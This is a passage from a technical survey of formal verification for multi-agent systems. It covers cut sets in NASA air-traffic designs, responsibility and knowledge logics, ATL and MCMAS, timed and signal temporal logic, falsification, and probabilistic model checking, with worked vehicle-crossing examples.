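Minimal cut sets summarise all the dangerous combinations only if an extra fault never makes the system safer. This condition holds when a fault may cause trouble at any moment but need not. It fails if, for example, the model includes a fault that forces vehicle 2 to stay parked, because adding that fault to {m, s} removes the collision.

### Cut sets in air traffic control

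The best-documented application to several interacting agents is a decade old and concerns air traffic control. NASA was designing a more automated system for the United States and had to decide which computers should keep aircraft apart. Ground-separated aircraft follow instructions from air traffic control, while self-separating aircraft carry their own software for detecting and resolving conflicts. The hazard was loss of separation, in which two aircraft come within 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

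*Comparing Different Functional Allocations in Automated Air Traffic Control Design* (Mattarei, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) models air traffic without any geometry. Each aircraft has an intended "conflict area" for each of four time windows (current, near, mid and far). Two aircraft with the same area in the same window are heading for a conflict, and if that window is the current one, they have lost separation. As time passes, the near intentions become the current ones. The team injected faults such as losing contact with air traffic control, losing the broadcast link between aircraft, and failing to compute a resolution.

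They then varied one design choice, whether ground-separated aircraft broadcast their far intentions to the others. For two aircraft of each kind, the minimal cut sets for loss of separation were:

| Faults in the cut set | Far intentions not shared | Far intentions shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 35 |

Sharing makes the system more tolerant of faults even though the number of cut sets up to size three rises from 44 to 52, so comparing designs by their total number of cut sets would be misleading. For example, without sharing, a ground-separated and a self-separating aircraft can lose separation if both completely lose contact with air traffic control. With sharing, the self-separating aircraft can see where the other intends to go and avoid it, so the same two faults cause a loss of separation only in combination with others. Three cut sets of three faults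 and one of four replace the original pair.

Mattarei and colleagues also describe how a list of minimal sets can leave out dangerous combinations of faults. Their first model had one fault for any loss of communication with the ground, from a brief gap to permanent silence. Because permanent silence could cause a loss of separation by itself, the list excluded every larger combination containing that fault, including those in which a brief gap is dangerous only together with other faults. They solved this by adding a separate fault for partial loss, with a limit on how often it occurs.

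Defining the hazard as a loss of separation between *any* two aircraft also hid a way that faults can spread. The results looked reasonable, but when the team checked each pair separately, they found that a fault on a third aircraft could cause two others to lose separation. Self-separating aircraft change their behaviour when they know that a neighbour's broadcast link is broken, so the fault affects aircraft whose equipment works.

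### A search through 1,620 designs

A year later, the same group compared far more designs in *Model Checking at Scale* (Gario, Cimatti and colleagues, 2016). They varied six features, including the mix of aircraft, who separates whom, which aircraft has to give way and how many rounds of messages they exchange before manoeuvring. This gave 20,250 designs, of which NASA's experts chose 1,620 for full analysis. One model with adjustable parameters generated them all, each with up to four aircraft and 95 possible faults.

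The models had 10¹⁰⁷ states on average, too many to list, so the tools worked with compact descriptions of sets of states. On a cluster with 72 processor cores, checking the LTL properties took about five minutes per model. Validating the models and computing the cut sets were the slowest steps, taking less than an hour for most designs and several hours for about a tenth. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) introduced the tool used to compute the cut sets.

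Each model was checked against 346 properties, about two thirds of which tested the model itself. These checks guarded against vacuous results by confirming, for example, that each fault could occur and that aircraft could lose separation when nothing was keeping them apart.

Most designs avoided loss of separation when nothing failed. A design was guaranteed to do so if the ground separated all aircraft, or if it handled either the near-term or the long-term conflicts of the self-separating aircraft. With faults added, about ten single points of failure each affected more than a thousand designs, which suggested where better equipment would help most.

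The counterexamples also exposed three kinds of bad interaction, none of which involved a fault:

- Two self-separating aircraft each leave a conflict by moving to the same free area, like pedestrians who step aside in the same direction.
- Two pairs of aircraft each resolve their own conflict correctly, but one aircraft from each pair moves into the same area. Another round of messages is needed to resolve the new conflict.
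- A self-separating aircraft asks the ground for help and begins to follow its instructions. Nobody tells the other aircraft, which go on expecting it to behave as before.

NASA's researchers already knew about the first two, so finding them independently tested the method. The third was new and affected every design that allowed such requests, except those that assumed self-separating aircraft would resolve conflicts among themselves. The researchers proposed relaying the request to the other aircraft, or having the ground take their expectations into account. Like the stale clearance at the crossing, this hazard arises because one agent acts on outdated information about another.

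According to Gario and colleagues, NASA's system designers validated the results. This is good evidence that the method can find faults in a design before it is built, although the findings concern abstract models of early proposals. In an earlier study of one air traffic protocol, *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, two counterexamples revealed unexpected behaviour and led engineers to change the design. Dureja and Rozier later reused the 1,620 models in *More Scalable LTL Model Checking via Discovering Design-Space Dependencies (D3)* to test an algorithm that skips redundant checks. It was up to 9.4 times as fast as checking every property on every model, which improves the method but does not change the findings about air traffic.

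### Which agent is responsible

Cut sets identify equipment that has to fail. When all the equipment works and the hazard still occurs, an engineer or investigator may want to know which agent's choices caused it.

The obvious test for whether an event is a cause is to ask whether the hazard would have occurred without it. On the six-move path in the crossing, removing any one move keeps the vehicles from meeting at that point, so the test correctly but unhelpfully counts all six moves as causes, including the one in which vehicle 1 starts waiting.

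Researchers who study responsibility in multi-agent systems ask instead what the agents could have prevented. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, summarise the usual definition. A group of agents is responsible for an outcome if

1. the outcome occurred,
2. the group had a way to prevent it whatever the others did, and knew which way that was, and
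3. no smaller group within it did.

The requirement to know matters because someone standing in front of a locked safe knows that a code exists but not what it is.

Suppose vehicle 1 has just entered and vehicle 2, still cleared, follows it in. One step before the hazard, vehicle 2 could have prevented it by staying where it was. Only one vehicle moves at a time, and vehicle 2 might have moved before vehicle 1 could leave, so the definition makes vehicle 2 alone responsible. Two steps before the hazard, when both were cleared, either vehicle could have prevented it by staying out, so each is separately responsible. Responsibility therefore depends on how far back one looks. The logic that Gladyshev and colleagues propose can handle any fixed number of steps, but it cannot express "at some point in the past".

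The verdict on vehicle 2 is also harsh. The vehicle acted on a stale clearance, but it counts as responsible because it knew that staying put would be safe, as a vehicle outside the crossing always does. Responsibility under this definition depends on whether the agent knew a way to avoid the harm, not on whether it knew of any danger. The belief-level checks described earlier do take knowledge of danger into account. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, argue that certification sometimes has to consider what an agent believes as well, for instance to distinguish a car that speeds because it is mistaken about the limit from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

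### Responsibility for a risk

Gladyshev and colleagues instead criticise the usual definition for ignoring probability. In their first toy example, a patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying without treatment, and a medical agent can choose treatment A, B or C, which reduce the chance to 55, 30 or 10 per cent. Under the usual definition, the agent is never responsible for a death, even if it chooses A, because no treatment makes survival certain. In the second, a self-driving car has an accident risk of 0.001 per cent at its current speed. It can keep that speed, speed up and raise the risk to 0.005 per cent, or park and reduce it to zero. The car is responsible for any accident under the same definition, because it could have parked.

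They therefore compare definitions that depend on the risk an agent accepted, whether or not the harm occurs. The first of these, with a fixed limit, covers the same ground as Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games*. Applied to the two examples, the definitions give these results:

| An agent is responsible if | Treatments blamed | Driving choices blamed |
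|---|---|---|
| the harm occurred and it could have ruled the harm out | none | keeping speed or speeding up, if an accident follows |
| the risk exceeds a fixed limit that it could have met | A and B, if the limit is 20 per cent | speeding up, if the limit is 0.001 per cent |
| it did not make the risk as low as it could | A and B | keeping speed and speeding up |
| it increased the risk | none | speeding up |

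No row gives the intuitive answer in both columns for every purpose. Treatment A doesn't break the rule against increasing risk, although C would have been far better, and ordinary driving breaks the rule that requires the lowest risk. Gladyshev and colleagues accept this and leave the choice of definition to whoever applies the logic. For a multi-agent system, investigators should choose the definition before the analysis. Otherwise they can pick one that puts the blame on the agent they want to blame.

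Checking such a formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. But the model must be a tree, in which every state has at most one predecessor and so only one possible past. If each state offers two moves, a tree of k steps can have 2ᵏ branches, and the crossing's 16 states would already unroll into dozens of branches after six moves. The method is therefore better suited to analysing a short sequence of events than to searching everything a system might do.

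### Explanations written by language models

Someone still has to read the paths. *Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) summarises a survey at the engineering company Bosch. Engineers there had difficulty interpreting the output of verification tools and were more comfortable with an explained counterexample than with the raw output. The survey covered only one company and measured how comfortable engineers felt, so it doesn't show whether they went on to find the right cause.

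Language models can write such explanations for any counterexample, but there is little published evidence on how accurate the explanations are. In their review of research on language models and formal modelling, Newcomb and Ochoa describe preliminary experiments by Moreira and Campos, who gave GPT-4o and LLaVa 1.5 a CTL formula and a counterexample from the model checker NuSMV. In some trials the language model explained the path directly, and in others it rewrote an explanation produced by a pattern-based program. The explanations were inconsistent and, in a considerable number of cases, wrong. Both models are several generations old, so their error rate is weak evidence about current ones. Such errors are still worth guarding against, because a fluent explanation of the wrong cause leads to the wrong repair.

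Unlike most explanations, these can be checked by machine. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker to test language models' explanations of an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Explanations of counterexamples can be tested similarly. If the proposed cause of the collision is that both vehicles wait at once, the engineer forbids that situation in the model and runs the checker again. Four of the twelve shortest paths remain, so the explanation is wrong. The same test leaves no paths when the proposed cause is that both vehicles are cleared at once.

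## What agents know and what they can bring about together

Under the usual definition, a group of agents is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome and knew how. LTL and CTL can express neither condition, because their formulas describe only states and paths. They can express that vehicle 1 drives into an occupied crossing, but not that it does so without knowing the crossing is occupied. The CTL formula EF(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂) is true if some combination of the vehicles' moves leads to a collision, but it doesn't specify whether vehicle 2 could force a collision even if vehicle 1 tries to avoid it. Expressing both conditions requires an operator for knowledge and another for what a group of agents can ensure.

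### Knowledge as indistinguishable states

Two global states are indistinguishable for agent i if agent i has the same local state in both. The formula Kᵢ p ("agent i knows p") is true in a global state if p holds in every reachable global state that agent i cannot distinguish from it.

Suppose a vehicle's local state is just its own position. In (cleared, away) the crossing is empty, but vehicle 1 cannot distinguish this state from (cleared, crossing), which the original model can also reach. So K₁ ¬crossing₂ is false, and the following hazard formula is true at the start:

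EF(cleared₁ ∧ ¬K₁ ¬crossing₂).

Vehicle 1 can be ready to enter the crossing without knowing that it is empty. The system can reach such a state in two moves, while a collision takes six, so checking the formula reveals the stale clearance well before anyone is in danger.

One of the earlier repairs prevents a vehicle from being cleared while the other is cleared or crossing. Under that rule, the only reachable states with vehicle 1 cleared are (cleared, away) and (cleared, waiting). K₁ ¬crossing₂ is true in both, so the hazard formula is now false. Vehicle 1 still observes only its own position, but it knows more because vehicle 2 now follows a different rule. The checker computes this kind of knowledge from the whole model, whereas the beliefs in a BDI program are stored entries that can be false.

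Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, calls this a very strong notion of knowledge. The agent knows every logical truth, and it always knows what it does and does not know. A real controller may fail to draw conclusions that its local state supports, so when the checker finds that an agent knows something, someone still has to confirm that the program uses that knowledge. A cleverer program with the same local states could not supply knowledge that the checker finds missing.

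The definition can also be too strict. The formula EF(stall ∧ ¬K stall), where K refers to the pilot, seems to express that an aircraft can stall without the pilot's knowledge. But ¬K stall holds if just one of the states that the pilot cannot rule out is not a stall, even if all the others are. Raimondi describes a version that counts states instead, in which the pilot lacks awareness of the stall if fewer than 5 per cent of the states that the pilot cannot distinguish from the actual one are stalls. He notes that the limit is arbitrary. The count also gives every state the same weight, so the result can change when a modeller splits one state into several.

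Three notions of knowledge apply to groups. *Everybody knows* p if each member knows it. A fact is *distributed knowledge* if it follows from the members' combined knowledge, and *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. In the state (cleared, crossing), neither vehicle knows that one of them is cleared while the other is crossing. But their two positions together identify the state, so this is distributed knowledge, and a radio message could pass it to the vehicle that needs it. Raimondi illustrates common knowledge with a father who has seen his daughter smoking without her noticing. Both know that she smokes, but it isn't common knowledge, because she doesn't know that he knows.

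### What a group can ensure

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), introduced ATL for systems whose parts make their own choices. One of their examples is a protocol that lets several processors share memory. Engineers had required that a processor a can always get access, and had written this in CTL as AG(EF read ∧ EF write). That formula is true even if a gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL version is

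AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write),

where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ means that a can ensure what follows, whatever the others do.

Whether a formula beginning with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is true for a group of agents A depends on a game between two players. At each step the first player chooses a move for every agent in A, then the second player chooses for all the other agents, and these moves determine the next state. The game never ends, and the first player wins if the resulting infinite path satisfies the temporal formula. A strategy assigns a move to every finite sequence of states that can occur. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is true if the first player has a strategy that wins whatever the second player does. The agents outside A need not be hostile, since the second player only represents the worst case. If A is empty, the operator means "on all paths", and if A contains every agent, it means "on some path", so CTL is a special case.

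To turn the crossing into a game, one has to give the vehicles something to choose. A vehicle whose turn it is may now *go*, which means attempting the next move in the table, or *stay*. A third player, the scheduler, decides whose turn it is. Let h stand for the hazard crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂. The formula

⟨⟨vehicle 2, scheduler⟩⟩F h

is then true in the states from which vehicle 2 can force a collision if the scheduler favours it.

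The checker searches backwards from the hazard as before, but it adds a state only if the group can ensure that the next state is already in the set. In the first round it adds (crossing, cleared), because the scheduler can give vehicle 2 the turn and vehicle 2 can drive in. It does not add (cleared, crossing), because a collision would then require vehicle 1 to drive in, and vehicle 1 may stay where it is. The second round adds nothing, so the set ends with 2 states, whereas the search for EF h ended with all 16. The group therefore cannot force a collision from the start, but vehicle 1 can no longer prevent one if it enters while vehicle 2 is cleared.

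As in CTL, model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula, but when the model is a game, its size includes every combination of simultaneous moves.

When agents move simultaneously, showing that one agent cannot force an outcome doesn't show that another can prevent it. Suppose two vehicles meet on a narrow road and each swerves left or right at the same moment. Neither can force a collision, and neither can prevent one. The inference is valid only when agents choose one at a time, as in the crossing.

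### Safety joined to the task

At the start of the crossing, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬h is true under any rule, because vehicle 1 can simply never enter. As with safety formulas in LTL, a useful claim has to include the vehicle's task. Let done₁ be a fact that becomes true when vehicle 1 first leaves the crossing, and stays true. The claim is

⟨⟨1⟩⟩(¬h U done₁).

This is false under the original rule, even if the scheduler keeps giving both vehicles turns. Vehicle 2 can become cleared and stay in that state. If vehicle 1 then enters, vehicle 2 may get the next turn and follow it in. If vehicle 1 never enters, it never completes its task.

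The two vehicles together can do better. With the same scheduler,

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩(¬h U (done₁ ∧ done₂))

is true, because vehicle 2 can stay away until vehicle 1 has left, and vehicle 1 can then stay away while vehicle 2 crosses. The assumption about turns is necessary, since a scheduler that ignored vehicle 1 for ever would defeat any agreement. For designers, the pair of results means that the maker of one vehicle cannot solve the problem by improving that vehicle alone. The makers have to agree on a convention or change the rule.

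Even after the rule change, vehicle 1 partly depends on vehicle 2. With the signal box that records whose turn it is, collisions are impossible, but vehicle 1 can't ensure that it gets across, because vehicle 2 may stay in the crossing. The earlier proof that vehicle 1 always gets in did not cover this case, because vehicles in that model could not stay there.

Alur and colleagues show a similar dependence with a train and a gate controller. The train requests entry, and the controller may grant, refuse or postpone the request. The controller can always keep out a train that has no permission, but the train cannot ensure that it gets in, because the controller may refuse every time. If the controller must satisfy strong fairness for granting requests, the train can ensure entry, provided that it asks again after each refusal. Weak fairness is not enough, for the same reason as in the repaired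 crossing.

### What the agents see and remember

So far, each vehicle could base its choices on the whole global state. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, by van der Hoek and Wooldridge, adds knowledge operators to ATL, but these operators do not by themselves prevent a strategy from depending on facts the agent does not know. If an agent does not know the code to a locked safe, each possible state has a code that works, but no single code works in all of them. An agent with a limited view needs a *uniform* strategy, which chooses the same action in all states the agent cannot distinguish.

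For the crossing, the answer changes with what each vehicle observes and remembers. The scheduler again gives both vehicles endlessly many turns.

| Each vehicle has | Can the pair get both across safely? |
|---|---|
| a view of the whole state, including who has already crossed | yes: vehicle 2 stays away until vehicle 1 has left |
| a view of its own position, and no memory | no: to get across, each must choose "go" in every position, which brings back the original hazard |
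| the same view, plus a one-step radio signal when the other vehicle leaves, and no memory | no: the signal may come when the vehicle doesn't have the turn, and is then lost |
| the same view and signal, with memory | yes: vehicle 2 waits for the signal, remembers it and goes when it next has the turn |

One stored bit per vehicle is enough in the last row, where vehicle 1 has to remember only that it has already crossed.

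These differences have a large effect on the cost of checking. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, collects the results:

| Agents have | ATL with perfect information | ATL with imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| no memory beyond the current state | polynomial time | polynomial time if a solver for problems such as SAT answers questions along the way (the class Δ₂ᵖ) |
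| memory of the whole history (perfect recall) | polynomial time | undecidable |

With perfect information, the checker can choose actions for each state separately. Memory doesn't help agents achieve a plain ATL objective, because the current state contains all the information they need to choose an action. With imperfect information, an agent must choose the same action in all states it can't tell apart, so the checker has to consider whole strategies. Strategies that meet this condition are called uniform. A vehicle with four positions and two actions has 2⁴ = 16 uniform strategies without memory, and two such vehicles have 16² = 256 joint strategies. An agent with 40 local states and two actions has about 10¹².

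Perfect recall makes the problem harder because an agent can learn from everything it has seen. For one agent the problem remains decidable, though Alur and colleagues show that it can take exponential time. The checker can summarise the agent's history as the set of states the agent still considers possible, and 16 global states have at most 65,535 such sets. For several cooperating agents, no finite summary is enough in general, because each agent's best move depends on what the others have seen, which affects what they will do, and so on. The problem is then undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. Particular cases can still be solvable, for example when the agents form a hierarchy in which each sees at least as much as the next.

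Tools therefore check approximations of the original problem. Those that Malvone lists include assuming that the agents have perfect information and giving them only bounded memory. If a group cannot ensure something with perfect information, it can't do so with less, so a "no" from the first method is reliable but a "yes" may not be. With bounded memory, a "yes" is reliable because the group could do the same with perfect recall, but a "no" may be wrong. An engineer who asks whether an intruder could force a collision may safely assume that the intruder has perfect information. Making the same assumption about vehicles that are supposed to avoid a collision can produce false reassurance.

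A third substitute restricts agents to *natural strategies*, which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if I know the crossing is empty, go; otherwise, stay". The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. Model checking is decidable even when the conditions refer to the past, and an engineer could program the resulting strategy. According to Malvone, it is still an open question how to measure the length of such a list.

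ATL also cannot express that agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. Strategy Logic can, because its formulas name individual strategies. But with perfect recall, the time needed to check these formulas grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, even when the agents see everything. If the outcomes of moves are probabilistic, the model becomes a stochastic game, which needs a logic that can express probabilities.

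### The model checker MCMAS

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes an open-source tool that checks CTL, knowledge and ATL formulas on the same model. Its input language, ISPL, closely follows the modelling scheme described earlier, except that each agent has its own transition function, which updates the variables that make up its local state. An agent can react to other agents' actions but cannot read their private variables, so the program text determines what each agent knows. MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams and can display a counterexample or, for a formula about what is possible, an example path. The number of agents is fixed, but *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions without that limit.

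MCMAS leaves out perfect recall because of the undecidability result, but a user can give an agent extra variables to store part of its past. The tool offers two readings of the ATL operator. In the first, agents may choose different actions in states that they cannot distinguish, which Lomuscio and colleagues describe as a kind of guessing. In the second, the tool fixes one action for each local state and looks for a combination of choices that makes the formula true. If the two vehicles see only their own positions and have no memory, MCMAS finds that they can get across safely under the first reading but not under the second. Only the second reading describes what real vehicles could do, so a report of such a result should state which one the tool used.

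*Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), by Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues, applies model checking to Autosub6000, an unmanned submarine that surveys the sea floor and has travelled under Antarctic ice, out of reach of its mother ship. The researchers started from an engineering model of about 15,000 lines in Simulink and Stateflow, two standard design tools. A compiler translated it into 27 ISPL agents, including the environment and a human observer on the ship. With the vehicle's engineers, the researchers chose 13 faults to inject and wrote 85 formulas about fault tolerance, recovery and diagnosis.

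Knowledge is useful here because tolerating a fault often depends on noticing it. The requirement that agent i eventually diagnoses a fault is

AG(fault → AF Kᵢ fault).

A temporal formula can specify that an alarm eventually sounds, but the alarm might also sound when there is no fault. A formula specifying that an agent knows about the fault requires the agent to be in a local state that occurs only when the fault is present. Ezekiel and Lomuscio automated this kind of analysis and applied it to the token ring protocol for local networks.

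The submarine model had about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states. MCMAS checked all 85 formulas in just under two hours, using about 203 megabytes of memory, on a computer of that period. This shows that knowledge formulas are practical for a design of realistic size. The study used only temporal and knowledge operators, so it is not evidence about ATL. The checks also exposed bugs that were in the model, not the submarine. Ezekiel and colleagues attribute these to minor oversights in their own analysis of the vehicle and corrected them before continuing. Finding the bugs made the model more credible.

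### Recent work on knowledge and strategy

Researchers continue to design logics that combine the two operators. Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) do so in their work on responsibility for risks, using toy examples. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on modelling. It describes agents in a process calculus, an algebra of programs that send and receive messages, and lets the messages carry knowledge as well as data. Its logic, ATLE, adds knowledge operators to ATL.

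They tested it only on a small example, in which a ground station orders two drones to attack a target. The model has five global states. Of the five formulas they checked, three were true and two false. One of the false formulas states that the two drones can bring about knowledge of the attack order without the station. The drones cannot do this because only the station sends orders, and a reader can see that from the diagram of the model.

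Yu and colleagues report no run times and no larger model. Their algorithm is unlikely to scale well because it tries the group's partial strategies one by one. A partial strategy picks an action in some states and leaves the others open, so with two actions there are 3⁵ = 243 partial strategies for five states and about 7 × 10²³ for 50 states.

They also count something as distributed knowledge only if a single member of the group knows it, so comparing their results with those of other tools requires care. Under that definition, the two vehicles in (cleared, crossing) have no distributed knowledge of the danger, although their positions together reveal it.

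## Deadlines, physical quantities and probabilities

The logics described so far cannot express how soon something happens, how close two agents come or how likely a hazard is. Two aircraft that pass a metre apart satisfy G ¬collision, and EF hazard is true whether the hazard occurs daily or once in a billion runs. Timed automata add clocks, signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities such as distance, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds bounds on probability.

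### Clocks and deadlines

A timed automaton is a transition system with clocks that all run at the same speed. The modeller controls its timing with

- guards, which are conditions on the clocks for making a move, such as x ≥ 0.1
- resets, which set a clock back to zero when a move occurs
- invariants, which limit how long the automaton may stay where it is. Under the invariant x ≤ 0.25, it has to leave before clock x passes 0.25.

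The farm robot's controller had two abstract time units to turn off its lamp. A walking person reaches the red zone about 0.43 seconds after the robot detects them, so with a small margin the requirement in seconds becomes

G(seen → F≤0.4 off),

where 0.4 is a time instead of a number of steps.

Suppose the controller takes between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds to decide and the lamp's switch takes between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds to act. The model resets a clock at detection and again at the decision, with the lower limits as guards and the upper limits as invariants. The formula fails, and in the counterexample both parts are as slow as the model allows, so the lamp is lit for 0.45 seconds and the person is in the red zone for the last 0.02 seconds. A switch that always acts within 0.15 seconds would fix the design.

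Clock values vary continuously, so such a model has infinitely many states, and the checker has to group clock values that it can treat alike. The result also depends on the invariants, which are assumptions about the hardware. If an invariant requires a decision within 0.25 seconds but a busy processor sometimes takes half a second, the model omits those slower runs. A badly chosen invariant can also stop time in the model. If the controller must leave a state within 0.25 seconds but can only leave when a message arrives, the model has no legal continuation when the message is late, and the checker misses any hazard after that point.

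The timed automata in the platoon study by Kamali and colleagues did not represent the vehicles' positions during the lane change. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds a separate controller for this manoeuvre. The agent's program stayed the same and earlier work had already verified the spatial part, so the researchers had to recheck only the timing.

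### Distances and margins

STL formulas describe signals, which are quantities that change over continuous time. Suppose two roads cross at right angles. Vehicle 1 starts 30 metres from the crossing and drives at 10 metres per second. Vehicle 2 starts 40 metres away, at a constant speed between 5 and 15 metres per second. If d is the distance between them, the requirement that they stay more than 2 metres apart for the next ten seconds is

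G[0,10](d > 2).

STL gives each formula a truth value and a robustness score, which is the margin by which the formula holds or fails. A positive score means the formula holds, and a negative score means it fails. The score of d > 2 at a given moment is d − 2. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest score in its time interval, and F takes the largest.

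If neither vehicle brakes, the score depends on the speed of vehicle 2:

| Speed of vehicle 2 (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 13 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

At 12 metres per second the requirement still holds, but a distance error of more than 0.6 metres could change the verdict. The first three rows all have the verdict "true", which doesn't show how quickly the margin shrinks.

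If a formula uses "and" to join a condition on distance in metres with a condition on speed in kilometres per hour, its score is the smaller of the two conditions' scores, even though their units are not comparable. Engineers usually rescale the quantities before computing the score.

### Falsification

A falsification tool chooses inputs, simulates the system, computes the score and then chooses new inputs to try to lower the score. It stops when the score becomes negative, because that simulation is a counterexample. In the table's example, the tool might start vehicle 2 at 8 metres per second, keep increasing its speed because the score falls, and reach a violation at 13. Falsification needs only a simulator, so it also works on systems with neural networks or complicated physics that a model checker cannot handle.

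A violation may still exist even if the tool finds none. Suppose engineers make vehicle 1 brake whenever it predicts a close pass, but a fault in this repair makes it stop in the middle of the crossing when vehicle 2 drives at between 7.00 and 7.01 metres per second. The fault does not affect the scores at 6.9 and 7.1, so lowering the score step by step does not lead to the faulty range. That range covers a thousandth of the possible speeds, and 1,500 random simulations would miss it with probability 0.999^1500, or about 22 per cent. If the fault also required a second input to lie within a thousandth of its range, the simulations would almost certainly miss it.

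A limit of 1,500 simulations is realistic. In the 2025 ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, each tool gets ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). The benchmarks include a group of cars that chase one another and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. For one set of benchmarks, the study sets each input signal at evenly spaced moments and fills in a smooth curve between them. This makes the search manageable but excludes inputs that jump between two of those moments.

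The competition also shows that a tool can miss an existing violation. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), FREAK needed very few simulations in the 2024 round but failed to find a violation in either the F-16 benchmark or another called AFC33. A different tool, DTFAL, found violations in both.

Proving that a system satisfies an STL formula requires an exhaustive method, and no algorithm can decide every case for general equations of motion. Researchers therefore limit either the length of the runs or the formulas and models they accept. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, proposes a variant of STL intended to make verification decidable.

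### How likely a hazard is

A falsifier searches for bad inputs deliberately, so the number of violations it finds doesn't measure how often they would occur in use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a similar gap in exhaustive checks. FDR, the checker used for the farm robot, verified a robot's logic and timing but did not account for random collisions, bursts of radiation or a drained battery, so the paper adds a probabilistic model in PRISM.

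The simplest such model is a Markov chain, a transition system in which every move has a probability and the probabilities of the moves out of each state add up to 1. PCTL replaces CTL's path quantifiers with a bound on probability. If h stands for the hazard of both vehicles being in the crossing, then

P<0.01[F h]

is true in a state if the paths from there that reach the hazard have a total probability below 1 per cent. Engineers can also write P=?[F h] and have the tool compute the probability.

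Probability can also replace a fairness assumption. In the repaired crossing, vehicle 1 could wait forever if vehicle 2 always moved first. If each vehicle is equally likely to move next, that path still exists but has probability zero, so vehicle 1 gets across with probability 1. AF crossing₁ remains false because it must hold on every path, however unlikely.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to work in the 1980s on algorithms that make random choices. Engineers now also use it to assess safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure for safety-critical systems. In an early study of a fault-tolerant circuit design, it revealed a flaw in a previous analysis that used a different method.

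### A thousand encounters

Suppose a vehicle fails to notice that a crossing is occupied with probability 0.001 at each encounter, independently of all other encounters. The chance that it notices every time in 1,000 encounters is 0.999^1000, or 0.368. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.632,

or about 63 per cent. A detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will probably fail at least once.

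Independence is a strong assumption because fog, low sun or a dirty lens affects many consecutive encounters. In every row of the following table, the average miss rate is still 0.001, so the expected number of misses in 1,000 encounters is one.

| How misses occur | Chance of at least one miss in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| independently | 63% |
| only in fog: 1 day in 100 is foggy, the vehicle then misses 10% of occupied crossings, and it has 10 encounters a day | 48% |
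| in runs: after each miss, the next encounter is also a miss with probability 0.5 | 39% |
| one vehicle in 1,000 has a dead sensor and misses every time | 0.1% |
| the sensor restarts at every thousandth encounter and misses it | 100% |

The average rate alone therefore shows only that the probability of a given vehicle having a miss is between 0.1 and 100 per cent. When misses cluster, a given vehicle is less likely to have one, but a vehicle that does is likely to have several, and the owner of the vehicle with the dead sensor can expect 1,000 misses.

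Clustering makes a hazard more likely when it requires two failures at once. In the earlier fault analysis, a collision at the signal box required both a lost message and a sensor that kept reporting an empty crossing. If each failure has probability 0.001 per encounter and they are independent, both occur in one encounter in a million on average, which gives a 0.1 per cent chance over 1,000 encounters. If a tenth of each component's failures instead come from a shared power supply that disables both, that chance rises to about 10 per cent, although neither component has become less reliable.

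### Choices left open

A Markov chain has no nondeterminism, so the modeller must give a probability for everything, including which agent moves next. A Markov decision process leaves some choices open, and the action chosen in each state determines the probabilities of the next states. A strategy makes all of these choices, which turns the decision process into a Markov chain. The checker can compute the highest probability of the hazard across all strategies, written Pmax=?[F h], and the lowest, written Pmin=?[F h].

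Suppose vehicle 2 is stopped in the crossing and vehicle 1 is waiting. At each step, either vehicle 2 leaves or vehicle 1 checks whether the crossing is clear. When vehicle 1 checks, it fails to detect vehicle 2 with probability 0.001 and drives into it. Otherwise, it keeps waiting.

If a fair coin decides between leaving and looking, the model is a Markov chain. The probability x of a collision satisfies

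x = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.001 + 0.999x),

so x is about 0.001. If the choice is open, the lowest probability is 0, because vehicle 2 may leave immediately. The highest is 1, because vehicle 2 may stay while vehicle 1 looks again and again until it misses. Requiring that vehicle 2 leave eventually would not help, since it could still stay long enough to bring the probability as close to 1 as one likes. But if vehicle 2 always leaves after at most ten looks, the worst case falls to 1 − 0.999^10, about 1 per cent.

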